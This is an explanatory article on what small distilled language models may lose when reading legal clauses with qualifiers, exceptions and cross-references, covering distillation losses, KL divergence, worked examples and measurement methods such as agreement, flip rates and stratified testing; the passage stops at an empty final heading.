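# What small distilled language models lose on legal text with qualifiers, exceptions and cross-references

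## Distillation, and why qualifiers matter in legal text

In knowledge distillation, engineers train a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student costs less to run, answers faster and fits on hardware that an organisation can keep on its own premises. Local hardware attracts law firms and public bodies, which are often not allowed to send their files off-site. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, lists extracting key information from contracts as a use of distilled models. It estimates that a student often keeps 80% to 95% of the teacher's quality on a given task, but cites no study for the range.

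This kind of average doesn't show where the missing 5% to 20% lies. That matters in legal text because a short phrase such as "except", "unless" or "subject to" can reverse the right answer to a question even if every other word stays the same. The guidance recommends distillation for narrow tasks with precise compliance requirements, which describes much legal work. It also acknowledges that training data will probably not cover all the edge cases when a task involves diverse topics and styles.

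### From next-token probabilities to a student

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The model then picks a token, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many small steps, where t₁ is the first token, t₂ the second, and so on:

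p(answer | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × p(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

Ordinary training raises the probability of the token that came next in a human text and treats all other tokens as equally wrong. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) started from the observation that some wrong answers are more wrong than others. A good image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. The teacher's full set of probabilities, called its soft targets, preserves this ordering, information that the correct label alone leaves out.

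There is a practical obstacle. A confident teacher gives its second and third choices probabilities so close to zero that they barely influence training. Hinton and his co-authors therefore divided the logits zᵢ by a temperature T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a teacher gives the answers "yes", "only with notice" and "no" the logits 6, 3 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At T = 3 they are 67%, 24% and 9%. The order has not changed, but the student now receives a usable signal about the conditional answer. Training then minimises

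soft-target loss = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ are the teacher's probabilities and qᵢ the student's, both at the same temperature. The loss is lowest when the two sets coincide. The factor T² is there because the training signal from soft targets shrinks roughly with 1/T². Where the correct answers are known, Hinton and colleagues added the ordinary loss on the correct label, usually with a much lower weight.

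In one of their tests on handwritten digits, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training material. The student still learned something about 3s from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. At first it misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, but this fell to 14 after the researchers corrected a single number, the student's bias against answering "3". Soft targets can therefore carry information about a kind of case missing from the training examples. This is encouraging for rare legal provisions, although digits are very different from contracts.

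Language models seem to need less softening than image classifiers. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a temperature of 1 produced the best students at every model size tested, and that temperatures above 3 made students worse, especially small ones. The paper's explanation is that a sentence, unlike a picture of a digit, has many valid continuations, so the teacher's unaltered probabilities already describe a real ambiguity.

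### Training on the teacher's text

Soft targets require access to the teacher's probabilities, and many developers have only the teacher's text. Sequence-level distillation gets by with that. The teacher writes an answer ŷ to each training prompt, and the student trains on ŷ as if a person had written it:

sequence-level loss = −log q(ŷ | prompt)

Here q is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's whole answer. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, derived this loss as an approximation for machine translation. The exact loss weights every possible answer by the teacher's probability for it, which requires a sum with exponentially many terms. They kept only the term for the best answer found by a search through the teacher's likely outputs. On average, that answer had 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German–English and 2.3% for Thai–English.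 Students trained on the generated translations still did better than students trained on word-by-word soft targets in English–German, and about as well in Thai–English.

A student can still score well on translation while losing information about the teacher's alternatives. For example, a teacher that has just written "The recipient may disclose the file to its accountant" might give 55% to a full stop and 45% to "if" (again invented numbers). Soft targets give the student both probabilities, while the generated text includes only the full stop. Drawing many answers per prompt would restore the proportions, but the student can't learn from one answer that a condition was almost as probable as none.

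The distinction matters in practice because the field has moved towards training on generated text. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift from copying a teacher's output behaviour to prompting the teacher for new training material on a chosen skill or subject. Generated text also lets a developer pair models from different families, because the teacher and student need not share a vocabulary.

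### Other ways to make a model smaller

Distillation trains a new model, the student, using the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Quantization keeps the existing model but stores its weights with fewer bits. Pruning sets some of the existing model's weights to zero, or removes whole neurons, according to some measure of their importance. A quantized or pruned model therefore starts as a degraded copy of the original. In the usual form of distillation, the student has its own weights and gets information about the teacher only through the teacher's outputs, so it has to learn anything those outputs don't show from another source. Xu and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly prune or quantize a closed commercial model, because they can't access its weights.

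Developers can also combine the methods. Kim and Rush pruned one of their students, leaving it with 13 times fewer parameters than the teacher and a small loss in translation quality. When a deployed model made this way misreads a clause, it may be hard to tell which step caused the error.

For law there is a test of quantization and distillation on the same questions. Biswas, Mikros and Zaghouani (2026), in *Compression Through a Context Lens*, used 500 multiple-choice questions on Saudi law, in Arabic, and put them to each model both with and without the relevant legal passage. Storing the weights in 4 bits cut memory by 64% to 71% and moved accuracy without the passage by between −3.2 and +1.6 percentage points. Sequence-level distillation gave more variable results. A student with about 7 billion parameters scored 76.6% without the passage, against 77.2% for its teacher, the Arabic-centred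 model FANAR-9B. A student with half a billion parameters scored 52.8%. (The two experiments started from differently trained versions of the large models, so the figures do not isolate the effect of compression. With 500 questions, a single score is also uncertain by up to 4.4 points either way.)

The paper treats the scores without the passage as more informative, but the scores with the passage are more relevant to reading clauses, and some of them fell further. With the passage, the teacher built on Qwen2.5-7B, a general multilingual model, scored 98.6% and its 3-billion-parameter student scored 73.6%, a loss of 25 points. Without the passage, the loss was 11.6 points. One possible reason is that the teacher labelled the multiple-choice training questions without seeing the passage, so its students practised recall rather than reading. But a 2.7-billion-parameter student of a third teacher,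 JAIS-8B, showed the opposite pattern, losing only 1.4 points with the passage and 6.2 without it.

### One clause and three questions

The following clause is invented, but its parts are standard in confidentiality agreements:

> **9.1** The Recipient may not disclose Confidential Information, except to professional advisers bound by written duties of confidence, and subject to Section 9.2.
>
> **9.2** The Recipient must give the Discloser notice before any disclosure.

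The first seven words of 9.1 state the general rule. An exception follows, which is a provision that removes some cases from a general rule (contract lawyers also call it a carve-out). The exception contains a qualifier, "written". A qualifier is a word or phrase that limits, conditions or weakens a statement; other common ones are "material", "only if" and "to the extent that". "Subject to Section 9.2" is a cross-reference, which points to another provision that changes the meaning of this one. The capital letters in "Confidential Information" similarly signal that the contract defines the term elsewhere. If that definition covers only documents marked "confidential", the ban doesn't apply to an unmarked price list.

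Three questions show how much depends on these few words.

| Question | Right answer | Answer if the reader misses the deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| After giving notice, may the recipient show the file to an accountant who has signed a confidentiality undertaking? | Yes | No, without the exception that begins with "except" |
| After giving notice, may it show the file to an accountant who has promised secrecy over the telephone? | No | Yes, without "written" |
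| May it show the file to the accountant who signed, without telling the discloser first? | No | Yes, without Section 9.2 |

A reader who misses the exception is too cautious, and the client doesn't make a disclosure that the contract allows. A reader who misses "written" or Section 9.2 gives advice that would lead the client to breach the contract. Section 9.2 adds another difficulty, because the words that decide the third question are outside 9.1 and may be many pages away.

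Such reversals are easy to find in existing research material. *Prompt-Level Distillation* (2026), which proposes an alternative to fine-tuning small models, contains rules for deciding whether a confidentiality agreement supports the statement that the receiving party may keep copies. The correct label is "contradiction" if the agreement requires all copies to be returned or destroyed, with no exceptions. It changes to "entailment", meaning that the agreement supports the statement, if a phrase like "subject to", "except for" or "provided that" introduces an exception for legal or archival purposes.

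### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy is how often a model's answer matches the reference answer. Fidelity is how closely the student's behaviour matches the teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right. The simplest measure of fidelity is agreement, the share of inputs on which the two models give the same top answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), is a finer measure that compares all the teacher's probabilities pᵢ with the student's qᵢ. It is zero when they are identical. The reverse direction, from student to teacher, penalises different errors.

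*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which a student's accuracy fell as its fidelity to its teacher rose. Both were image classifiers of identical design, so a lack of capacity could not explain any difference between them. With a small set of training images, the student scored higher than its teacher on new images. Adding synthetic images to the training set made the student agree with the teacher more often but lowered its accuracy. A student that copied every answer would have exactly the teacher's score, so any gain has to come from inputs on which the two differ.

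Disagreement with the teacher is not generally a virtue. When Stanton and colleagues used a stronger teacher, a combination of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between agreement and the benefit of distillation for small training sets, although agreement never reached 100%. In a particle physics study, *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), distillation removed many more of the student's mistakes than it added. But on some inputs an equally small model trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, and on those inputs distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's errors. In language models, the link between agreement and performance can be weak. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in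 Knowledge Distillation*, found no statistically significant correlation between a student's performance in mathematical reasoning and its agreement with the teacher.

A hypothetical test of 100 yes-or-no questions about the confidentiality clause shows how accuracy differs from agreement. The general ban alone answers 90 of them, such as whether the recipient may post the file online or sell it to a competitor. The other ten depend on the exception, on "written" or on Section 9.2. The teacher gets five of the 90 wrong and all of the other ten right. The student gets all 90 right but only five of the other ten, which is no better than guessing. Both have an accuracy of 95%, but they agree on only 90 of the 100 questions.

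### What remains to be established

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that it is a mistake to infer from similar main scores that a student model is as good as its teacher at things the score does not measure. Wang calls a loss that the score misses an off-metric loss. The work is a position paper based on other people's experiments. None of the nine kinds of loss it lists concerns legal wording, though one, the loss of reliability at the edges of a model's abilities while its average performance holds up, comes close.

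In legal text, the question is whether a student that keeps its teacher's main score also keeps the teacher's correct answers when they depend on a qualifier, an exception or a cross-reference. A direct experiment is not hard to design. It would give a teacher and its students the same clauses, with and without the deciding words, and count the questions that the teacher gets right and a student gets wrong. It would also need to test a model of the student's size trained without a teacher, to separate the effect of distillation from the effect of being small.

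No published study appears to have measured how often distilled students agree with their teachers on legal text with qualifiers or exceptions, and most of the available evidence is indirect. Much of the work on fidelity concerns images or mathematics, and work on legal models tends to report only overall scores. In the Saudi experiment, Biswas and colleagues tested teachers and students on legal questions, but they reported accuracy, not agreement, so their figures don't show whether the student whose accuracy fell to 73.6% failed on questions with exceptions or on others.

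## Why a student can match its teacher on average and miss exceptions

Wang gives the name "retention assumption" to the inference from similar main scores to similar abilities, and writes it as follows:

m(S) ≈ m(T) ⟹ cᵢ(S) ≈ cᵢ(T)

Here m is the main score, S is the student and T is the teacher. Each cᵢ is an ability that matters for the intended use but that m does not measure directly, such as applying exceptions correctly in contract review.

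The inference fails because m is an average. If the answer depends on an exception in 5% of the questions, a student that gets only those questions wrong scores five points below a perfect teacher. If the share is 1%, the gap is one point, and a test with 500 questions, like the one on Saudi law, can't reliably detect that difference.

### Distillation as a lossy projection

A richer training signal narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Wang describes distillation as a lossy projection. In mathematics, a projection keeps some of an object's coordinates and drops the others. A floor plan, for example, keeps a building's length and width but drops its height, so two buildings of different heights can have the same floor plan.

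For a model M and an input x, let Φ(M, x) be the list of everything relevant that one could observe: the answer, the probabilities of other answers, the evidence cited, and so on. Let P_A be the projection that keeps only the items used in training or testing. Distillation aims for

P_A Φ(S, x) ≈ P_A Φ(T, x), for inputs x drawn from the distillation data

A student can match its teacher on average and still differ from it on a particular input. It may differ in something the distillation data didn't record, such as how confident it is in its answer, or on kinds of input that were scarce or absent in that data. For legal exceptions, the second possibility is probably more important, because developers nearly always record the answer but may have few examples of clauses in which an exception determines the answer.

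Wang's measure of the resulting off-metric loss is an average over a stress distribution, D_c, which is a set of inputs chosen because the ability c matters there:

Δ_c(T, S; D_c) = average over x in D_c of d_c(φ_c(T, x), φ_c(S, x))

The function φ_c specifies what to observe, and d_c measures the difference between the two models. To apply the formula to exceptions, we could let D_c be a set of questions whose answers depend on an exception, let φ_c be the model's top answer, and let d_c be 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. Δ_c is then the share of these questions that the student and teacher answer differently. Wang worries that this share can be large even when m(S) ≈ m(T).

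Wang sorts such losses into nine kinds:

| Kind of loss | What the student may lose while its main score holds |
|---|---|
| Predictive distribution | The teacher's probabilities for other answers, and its degree of uncertainty |
| Representation and relations | Internal structure behind the teacher's answers |
| Capability boundary | Reliability on unusual inputs, under attack or for particular groups |
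| Privacy and memorisation | The teacher's pattern of what it leaks from training data |
| Calibration and abstention | Confidence that matches accuracy, and declining to answer when unsure |
| Process and on-policy stability | Checking its own work and recovering from its own errors |
| Grounding and provenance | Choosing the right evidence and citing it correctly |
| Safety boundary | The line between refusing too much and refusing too little |
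| Long tail and diversity | Rare cases and minority answers |

A missed exception could belong in several rows of the table. If the student has rarely seen that type of exception, it is a long-tail loss. If the type is common but hard to apply, the capability boundary fits better. Wang says the supporting checklist of 50 papers is not a systematic meta-analysis, so the table lists losses worth checking for but doesn't estimate how often each occurs. Wang would have developers report these losses in a "Distillation Loss Statement".

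### A worked example with 5% exceptions

Suppose a teacher and a student answer yes-or-no questions about whether a recipient may disclose a file. In 95% of the questions the general ban applies, and the teacher gives "no" a probability of 0.99. In the other 5% an exception applies, and the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.99. The student cannot detect the exception, so it must give "no" the same probability, q, for every question. The value of q depends on the direction in which training compares the two models.

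Forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), weights each answer by the teacher's probability p, while reverse KL divergence, Σ q log(q/p), weights it by the student's probability q. Minimising forward divergence is equivalent to minimising Hinton and colleagues' soft-target loss at a temperature of 1, because the two differ only by a term that doesn't depend on the student. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual effects of each divergence. Forward divergence pushes a student to cover every answer to which the teacher gives meaningful probability, which can spread a small student's probabilities too widely. Reverse divergence tends to concentrate the student's probability on one likely answer and leave little for others.

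For the student in the example, the average forward divergence is

F(q) = 0.95 [0.99 log(0.99/q) + 0.01 log(0.01/(1 − q))] + 0.05 [0.01 log(0.01/q) + 0.99 log(0.99/(1 − q))]

Collecting the terms that contain q gives

F(q) = constant − 0.941 log q − 0.059 log(1 − q)

because 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941. The slope is zero where 0.941/q = 0.059/(1 − q), which means q = 0.941. The best fixed output is therefore 0.941 for "no" and 0.059 for "yes". These are the arithmetic means of the teacher's probabilities, weighted by how often each type of question occurs.

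The average reverse divergence is

R(q) = 0.95 [q log(q/0.99) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.01)] + 0.05 [q log(q/0.01) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.99)]

Setting its slope to zero gives

log(q/(1 − q)) = 0.95 log(0.99/0.01) + 0.05 log(0.01/0.99) = 0.9 log 99 ≈ 4.136

The odds of "no" against "yes" are thus about 62.5 to 1, so the best fixed output gives a probability of 0.984 to "no" and 0.016 to "yes".

A normalised geometric mean gives the same result. It multiplies the teacher's probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and then rescales the products to sum to 1. For "no" the product is 0.99^0.95 × 0.01^0.05 ≈ 0.787, and for "yes" it is 0.01^0.95 × 0.99^0.05 ≈ 0.013. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.984 and 0.016 again. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) derives both means for two answers, though for a different purpose. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues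 (2026) note in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* that the result also holds for any number of answers.

Both students answer "no" to every question, so each agrees with the teacher on 95% of the inputs but on none of the exceptions. In Wang's notation, Δ_c is 1, its highest possible value, yet a report could accurately give either student's overall agreement as 95%.

### What the direction of the divergence changes

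The two students give identical answers with different confidence. If the teacher's probabilities are accurate, "no" is correct for 94.1% of the questions. The student trained with forward divergence assigns "no" that probability, while the one trained with reverse divergence assigns it 98.4% and is overconfident. If a firm sent every answer with confidence below 95% to a lawyer, the lawyer would have to check all of the first student's answers and none of the second's. Neither student's confidence varies between questions, so it can't be used to identify the exceptions.

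*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) proves a general relation that explains why the first student spreads its probability over more answers than its teacher does. Entropy, −Σ q log q, increases with this spread. Once training with forward divergence has settled, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus the divergence that remains between them. In the example, the teacher's entropy is 0.056 and the remaining divergence is 0.168, so the student's entropy is 0.224 (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms). The exceptions are only 5% of the inputs but account for about 82% of the remaining divergence. Missing them raises the training loss, but the loss is a single average, so it doesn't show that the exceptions are the source.

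Reverse divergence usually lowers a student's entropy below the teacher's, unless the gap between the two models is too large. The gap is too large in the example, since the second student has an entropy of 0.081. Zucchet and Linderman also tested real language models, training a student with 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics problems with three larger teachers. Forward divergence raised the student's entropy and reverse divergence lowered it with all three teachers. Whether the student trained on the teacher's text or its own had less effect. They ran each combination only once.

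Researchers disagree about which direction works better. According to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), recent methods for language models often report better results with reverse divergence. *Distillation Scaling Laws* recommends forward divergence, after a test with a teacher of 1.82 billion parameters and a student of 546 million. The student's cross-entropy, a measure of its prediction error on the data, was 2.42 with forward divergence and 2.70 with reverse (lower is better). Cross-entropy somewhat favours forward divergence, because it heavily penalises giving a low probability to a word that occurs. Neither result shows which student would handle exceptions better, and in the worked example the direction doesn't affect this.

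The choice of divergence matters only while the student falls short of its teacher. Zucchet and Linderman showed that the two objectives push a student in nearly the same direction when it is already close to a teacher it can reproduce. If a student misses exceptions, switching divergences is unlikely to be the main remedy, and the developer has to find out why the student couldn't follow the teacher.

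### Too little capacity

The student in the example cannot tell exceptions from other questions. A real student might have this problem because it has too few parameters to represent the distinction along with everything else it has to learn. In that case, the remedy is a larger student or a narrower task.

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, separate this cause from a shortage of data in a simple mathematical setting. Their teacher and student are linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight, add up the results and answer yes or no according to the sign. A student with enough capacity ends its training with the weights

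ŵ = w₀ + P_X (w* − w₀)

Here w₀ is the student's weight vector before training and w* is the teacher's. The projection P_X keeps only the part of their difference that the training inputs expose. For a student with too little capacity, a second formula replaces P_X with a projection that keeps only the part that the inputs expose and the student can represent.

Suppose a student model has one weight for the words of a ban and another for the word "except". If "except" never occurs in the training inputs, the second weight stays at its starting value, however long the training lasts. A student without the second weight can't use the word even if it occurs in every input. The two students would make the same mistakes on a test, but more training examples containing "except" would help only the first.

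Dang and colleagues also trained language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. For each problem, they collected answers from two larger teachers. They trained one copy of the student on the answers to which it already assigned the highest probability, and another on those to which it assigned the lowest. Training on the high-probability answers made the 1.5-billion-parameter student's own answers less probable under the teacher model, and training on the low-probability answers did not make them more probable. Both kinds of training brought the 7-billion-parameter student closer to the teacher.

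After five passes through the data, the smallest student scored 57.6% on a standard mathematics test when trained on the more likely answers and 44.4% when trained on the less likely ones. The largest student scored 92.0% and 93.0%, respectively. This suggests that unfamiliar material can hold back a small student and slightly help a larger one. The evidence is indirect for law, because the researchers varied the answers to the same mathematics problems and didn't add rare types of problems.

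### Too few exceptions in the training inputs

A student with enough capacity may still see too few exceptions to learn them. In the linear setting, one suitable example would be enough with unlimited training, because the formula depends on which features occur, not how often. In practice, training is limited and a rare exception contributes little to the loss, so training may end before the student learns it.

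An identity in *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026), a mathematical paper on another subject, shows how little a student gains by learning exceptions. It splits the average forward divergence into two parts. The first is the distance between the student's fixed output and the arithmetic mean of the teacher's outputs, which training can reduce to zero. The second is a remainder that no fixed output can remove, which is 0.168 nats in the worked example. The student can reduce this remainder only by learning to recognise exceptions, so the remainder measures how much it can gain by learning them.

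The remainder also has an upper limit that depends only on how common the exceptions are. The limit is 0.199 nats per question when exceptions occur in 5% of inputs, and 0.008 nats when they occur in 0.1%. A student that ignores an exception found in one contract in a thousand therefore does only slightly worse on its training objective, even if the exception decides a large claim whenever it arises.

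The direct remedy is to train the student on more clauses that contain exceptions, or to give those clauses more weight. Developers can do this easily if a teacher can label invented clauses. Soft targets may also help, as they did when Hinton and colleagues' student learned something about the digit 3 without seeing an example of it.

Adding exceptions to the training data does not help a student that can't detect them. If half the training questions in the worked example were exceptions, the student would give "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each under either direction of the divergence. If more than half were, it would answer "yes" to everything. On the original mix of questions, its agreement with the teacher would then fall from 95% to 5%, and it would tell clients they may disclose files in nearly every case where the contract forbids it.

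A developer can test the student on the exceptions it trained on to get some idea of which cause is responsible. If it fails even on those, adding more clauses of the same kind probably won't be enough, and longer training or a larger student is worth trying. If it handles those but fails on new ones, it probably needs more varied examples.

### A training signal that drops the teacher's alternatives

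Sequence-level distillation trains the student on one answer per question, without the probabilities of the others. This makes little difference in the worked example, because the teacher is nearly certain every time. A student trained only on the teacher's top answers would give "no" a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.941. If the student could detect the exceptions, the top answers would be enough to teach it how to handle them.

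The loss becomes serious when the teacher ranks the exception or condition second, as in the earlier example of a full stop (55%) or "if" (45%) after "accountant". If the developer always keeps the most probable text, a larger student would only learn to reproduce the full stop more exactly, and more prompts of the same kind would only add more examples with the full stop. The developer can fix this by training the student on the teacher's probabilities or by drawing several of the teacher's answers at random for each prompt.

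A student can miss information even when the teacher's probabilities are available. To save computing time, developers often compare the models on only the k most probable tokens. Zucchet and Linderman describe two ways of handling the other tokens. One rescales the k probabilities to add up to 1, so the student gets no signal about the other tokens. The other puts the remaining probability into a single category.

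The invented teacher described earlier gave "yes" 95%, "only with notice" 4.7% and "no" 0.2%. If each answer is one token and k = 1, the student learns nothing from the rescaled version, since "yes" has 100% for both models. With the extra category, the student learns to give about 5% to answers other than "yes", but it doesn't learn that nearly all of that 5% belongs to the conditional answer. In practice k is usually larger. One of Zucchet and Linderman's experiments used 100 tokens by default, which would normally include any plausible word for starting a condition.

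Tests of overall performance give mixed evidence on how much the training signal matters. Ramesh and colleagues compared sequence-level distillation, reverse divergence and a method that trains the student partly on its own text. Average scores in mathematics and common-sense reasoning did not differ significantly between the three methods. Scores for following instructions differed clearly, and only sequence-level distillation brought no significant improvement. This may be because open-ended instructions allow many good answers and a single text omits useful alternatives, but the study did not test that explanation.

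### Limits of the argument

This shows that a student can miss exceptions while matching its teacher on average, not that real students do. The worked example assumes that the student can't detect the exception, but real students may detect some or all exceptions. A student that missed one in five would still agree with its teacher on 99% of the questions in the example.

A student trained for one narrow task may have more capacity than it needs. Wang accepts that the main score may be enough for a narrow, low-risk task with stable inputs. In Zucchet and Linderman's simplified model of language, a student that had to learn only a small number of contexts became almost identical to its teacher under either divergence. Many legal tasks are similarly narrow. A model that only has to say whether a confidentiality clause contains an exception can often rely on words like "except" and "unless",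 which a simple text search can find. Deciding whether an exception for advisers bound by "written" duties covers an accountant who promised secrecy by telephone is harder. If the prompt leaves out a provision that the clause cross-references, the teacher lacks that text too, so distillation did not cause the resulting error.

It is also uncertain whether distillation generally discards rare patterns. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) counted how often internal features occur in a teacher, its student and a baseline model. Most features were rare, and their frequencies in the student closely resembled those in the teacher. The teacher shared 170 features with the student and 96 with the baseline. This is evidence against the idea that a student must lose whatever is rare. But the teacher had far fewer rare features than the baseline, and a student could match its teacher's frequencies and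 still apply a rare feature to the wrong inputs.

Finally, some of the teacher's answers are wrong. Wang notes that a student may improve on its teacher, sometimes by design. If the teacher reads an exception into a clause that has none, a student that applies the general rule is right to disagree. If the teacher overlooks a real exception and the student copies the mistake, their agreement rises. Ramesh and colleagues found that distilling from a teacher without expertise in the task could lower a student's performance by up to 40%. Wang's Δ_c compares the student only with the teacher, so anyone who uses it to count lost exceptions also needs the correct answer to every question.

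## How the loss is measured

To count the exceptions lost in distillation, a tester needs three answers to every question: the correct one (y), the teacher's (T) and the student's (S). Accuracy compares S with y, which doesn't show whether the teacher also got the question wrong. Agreement compares S with T, so it counts a shared mistake as a match.

### Accuracy and agreement

accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[S(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

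agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[S(xᵢ) = T(xᵢ)]

Here n is the number of questions, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy doesn't show errors that offset each other, as with the earlier teacher and student, which both scored 95% but made different mistakes.

Agreement reveals those differences, but it depends partly on accuracy. Two models with accuracies a and b must agree on at least a + b − 1 of the questions, because both are right on at least that many, and can agree on at most 1 − |a − b|. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 75% model agrees with the 95% model on at least 70% of inputs and the 55% model on at most 60%, although neither learned from it. To correct for this, they distil a second student in the same way from a different teacher. If the second student agrees with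 the first teacher as often as the first student does, the first student's agreement comes from general competence.

Agreement also doesn't measure changes in confidence. *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025) describes a case in which teacher and student choose the same answer, but the teacher gives it a probability of 99% and the student 51%. A firm using the earlier 95% threshold would send the student's answer to a lawyer but not the teacher's.

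### Distance between probabilities

The KL divergence from teacher to student, averaged over all the questions, captures this change. The drop from 99% to 51% contributes 0.62 nats. But if the teacher gives "yes" 51% and the student gives it 49%, the answer changes from "yes" to "no" and the divergence is only 0.0008 nats. KL divergence can therefore miss a reversed answer when the teacher was nearly undecided. It also requires access to both models' probabilities.

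Total variation, ½ Σⱼ |pⱼ − qⱼ|, is easier to interpret because it is the amount of probability that has moved from some answers to others. Here pⱼ and qⱼ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for answer j. Total variation is 0.48 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, cites a finding by Almeida Felicio that the average total variation was close to the share of changed answers in 19 compressed language models. That relation holds for averages but can fail for a single question, as the two cases above show.

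### Answer flips

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, use all three answers. They count a flip whenever compression turns a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one. If b answers are lost and c are gained, then

change in accuracy = (c − b)/n

flip rate = (b + c)/n

If a compressed model loses 60 correct answers and gains 60 others in 1,000 questions, its accuracy stays the same but its flip rate is 12%. When Dutta and colleagues tested six quantization schemes on seven sets of questions, accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. On multi-step mathematics problems, 12% to 30% of answers flipped in the 8-bit and 4-bit versions.

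Gains nearly match losses, even though a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one, because a small disturbance is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Wrong answers tend to have a smaller margin, which is the gap in probability between the top two options. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

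These experiments cover quantization and pruning. A distilled student is not an altered copy of its teacher, so there is less reason to expect its gains and losses to balance. Flips can still be counted for students, and the teacher's margins suggest where they may cluster. If a teacher is less certain about exceptions than about plain prohibitions, small deviations in the student will reverse more of the teacher's answers on exceptions.

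The flip rate excludes changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would have raised the count on MMLU by 43%. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so their flip rate is one minus agreement.

Some flips are noise caused by restarting a model, changing the software that runs it or grouping requests differently. *Sirius-Tiamat* describes work in which Blagojevich and Sunderland count only the flips in excess of this noise. A tester can estimate the noise by asking the teacher the same questions twice.

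### Text overlap

Summaries and other free text have no single right answer to compare. ROUGE and BLEU instead count the words that an output shares with a reference text. The simplest version of ROUGE divides the number of shared words by the number of words in the reference. BLEU looks at runs of one to four words:

BLEU = B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^¼

Here pₖ is the share of the output's k-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and B is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. For example, a reference summary of the confidentiality clause reads, "The recipient may disclose the file to advisers bound by written duties of confidence."

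| Student's summary | ROUGE-1 recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient may disclose the file to advisers bound by duties of confidence. | 93% | 0.79 |
| Advisers who owe written secrecy duties may see the file. | 43% | 0 |

The summary that omits "written" scores better than the one that keeps the condition in different words. A lawyer can avoid this problem by counting missing and false statements instead of using the score.

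In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) compare whole responses by converting each into an embedding (a list of numbers) and calculating the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Paraphrases can score well on this measure, but it gives one score for the whole text, so a missing condition may hardly change it.

### Splitting results by type of question

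Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 50 of them turn on an exception (invented numbers).

| Type of question | Questions | Same answer from teacher and student | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exception involved | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| An exception decides the answer | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 961 | 96.1% |

The overall figure of 96.1% weights each type by its frequency (0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60%). A student that agreed with its teacher on 96.1% of each type would get the same overall figure but be far safer to use on exceptions. In interviews for *Compress and Compare* (2024), which presents a tool for comparing compressed models, one practitioner said that quality on rare classes was the thing to care about.

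Fifty questions are too few for a precise estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for an observed share p of n questions:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, 30 out of 50 gives a range of about 46% to 72%. The student might do no better than chance, or it might match the teacher on nearly three-quarters of exceptions. Even 50 out of 50 would give a lower limit of 93%. The overall figure's range is only 94.7% to 97.1%, which makes it look more informative than it is.

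An estimate near 60% needs about 90 questions for a margin of 10 points either way, and about 370 for a margin of 5 points. If exceptions make up 5% of questions, a tester would have to draw about 7,400 questions at random to find 370 exceptions. It takes less work to collect exceptions deliberately and reweight the overall score afterwards. Qualifiers and cross-references need samples of similar size if they are to have their own scores. Testers should also assign the types before they see any results, or they may define "exception" by what the student got wrong. These sample sizes assume independent questions, so ten questions about one clause give less information than one question about each of ten clauses.

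### Editing the input without changing its meaning

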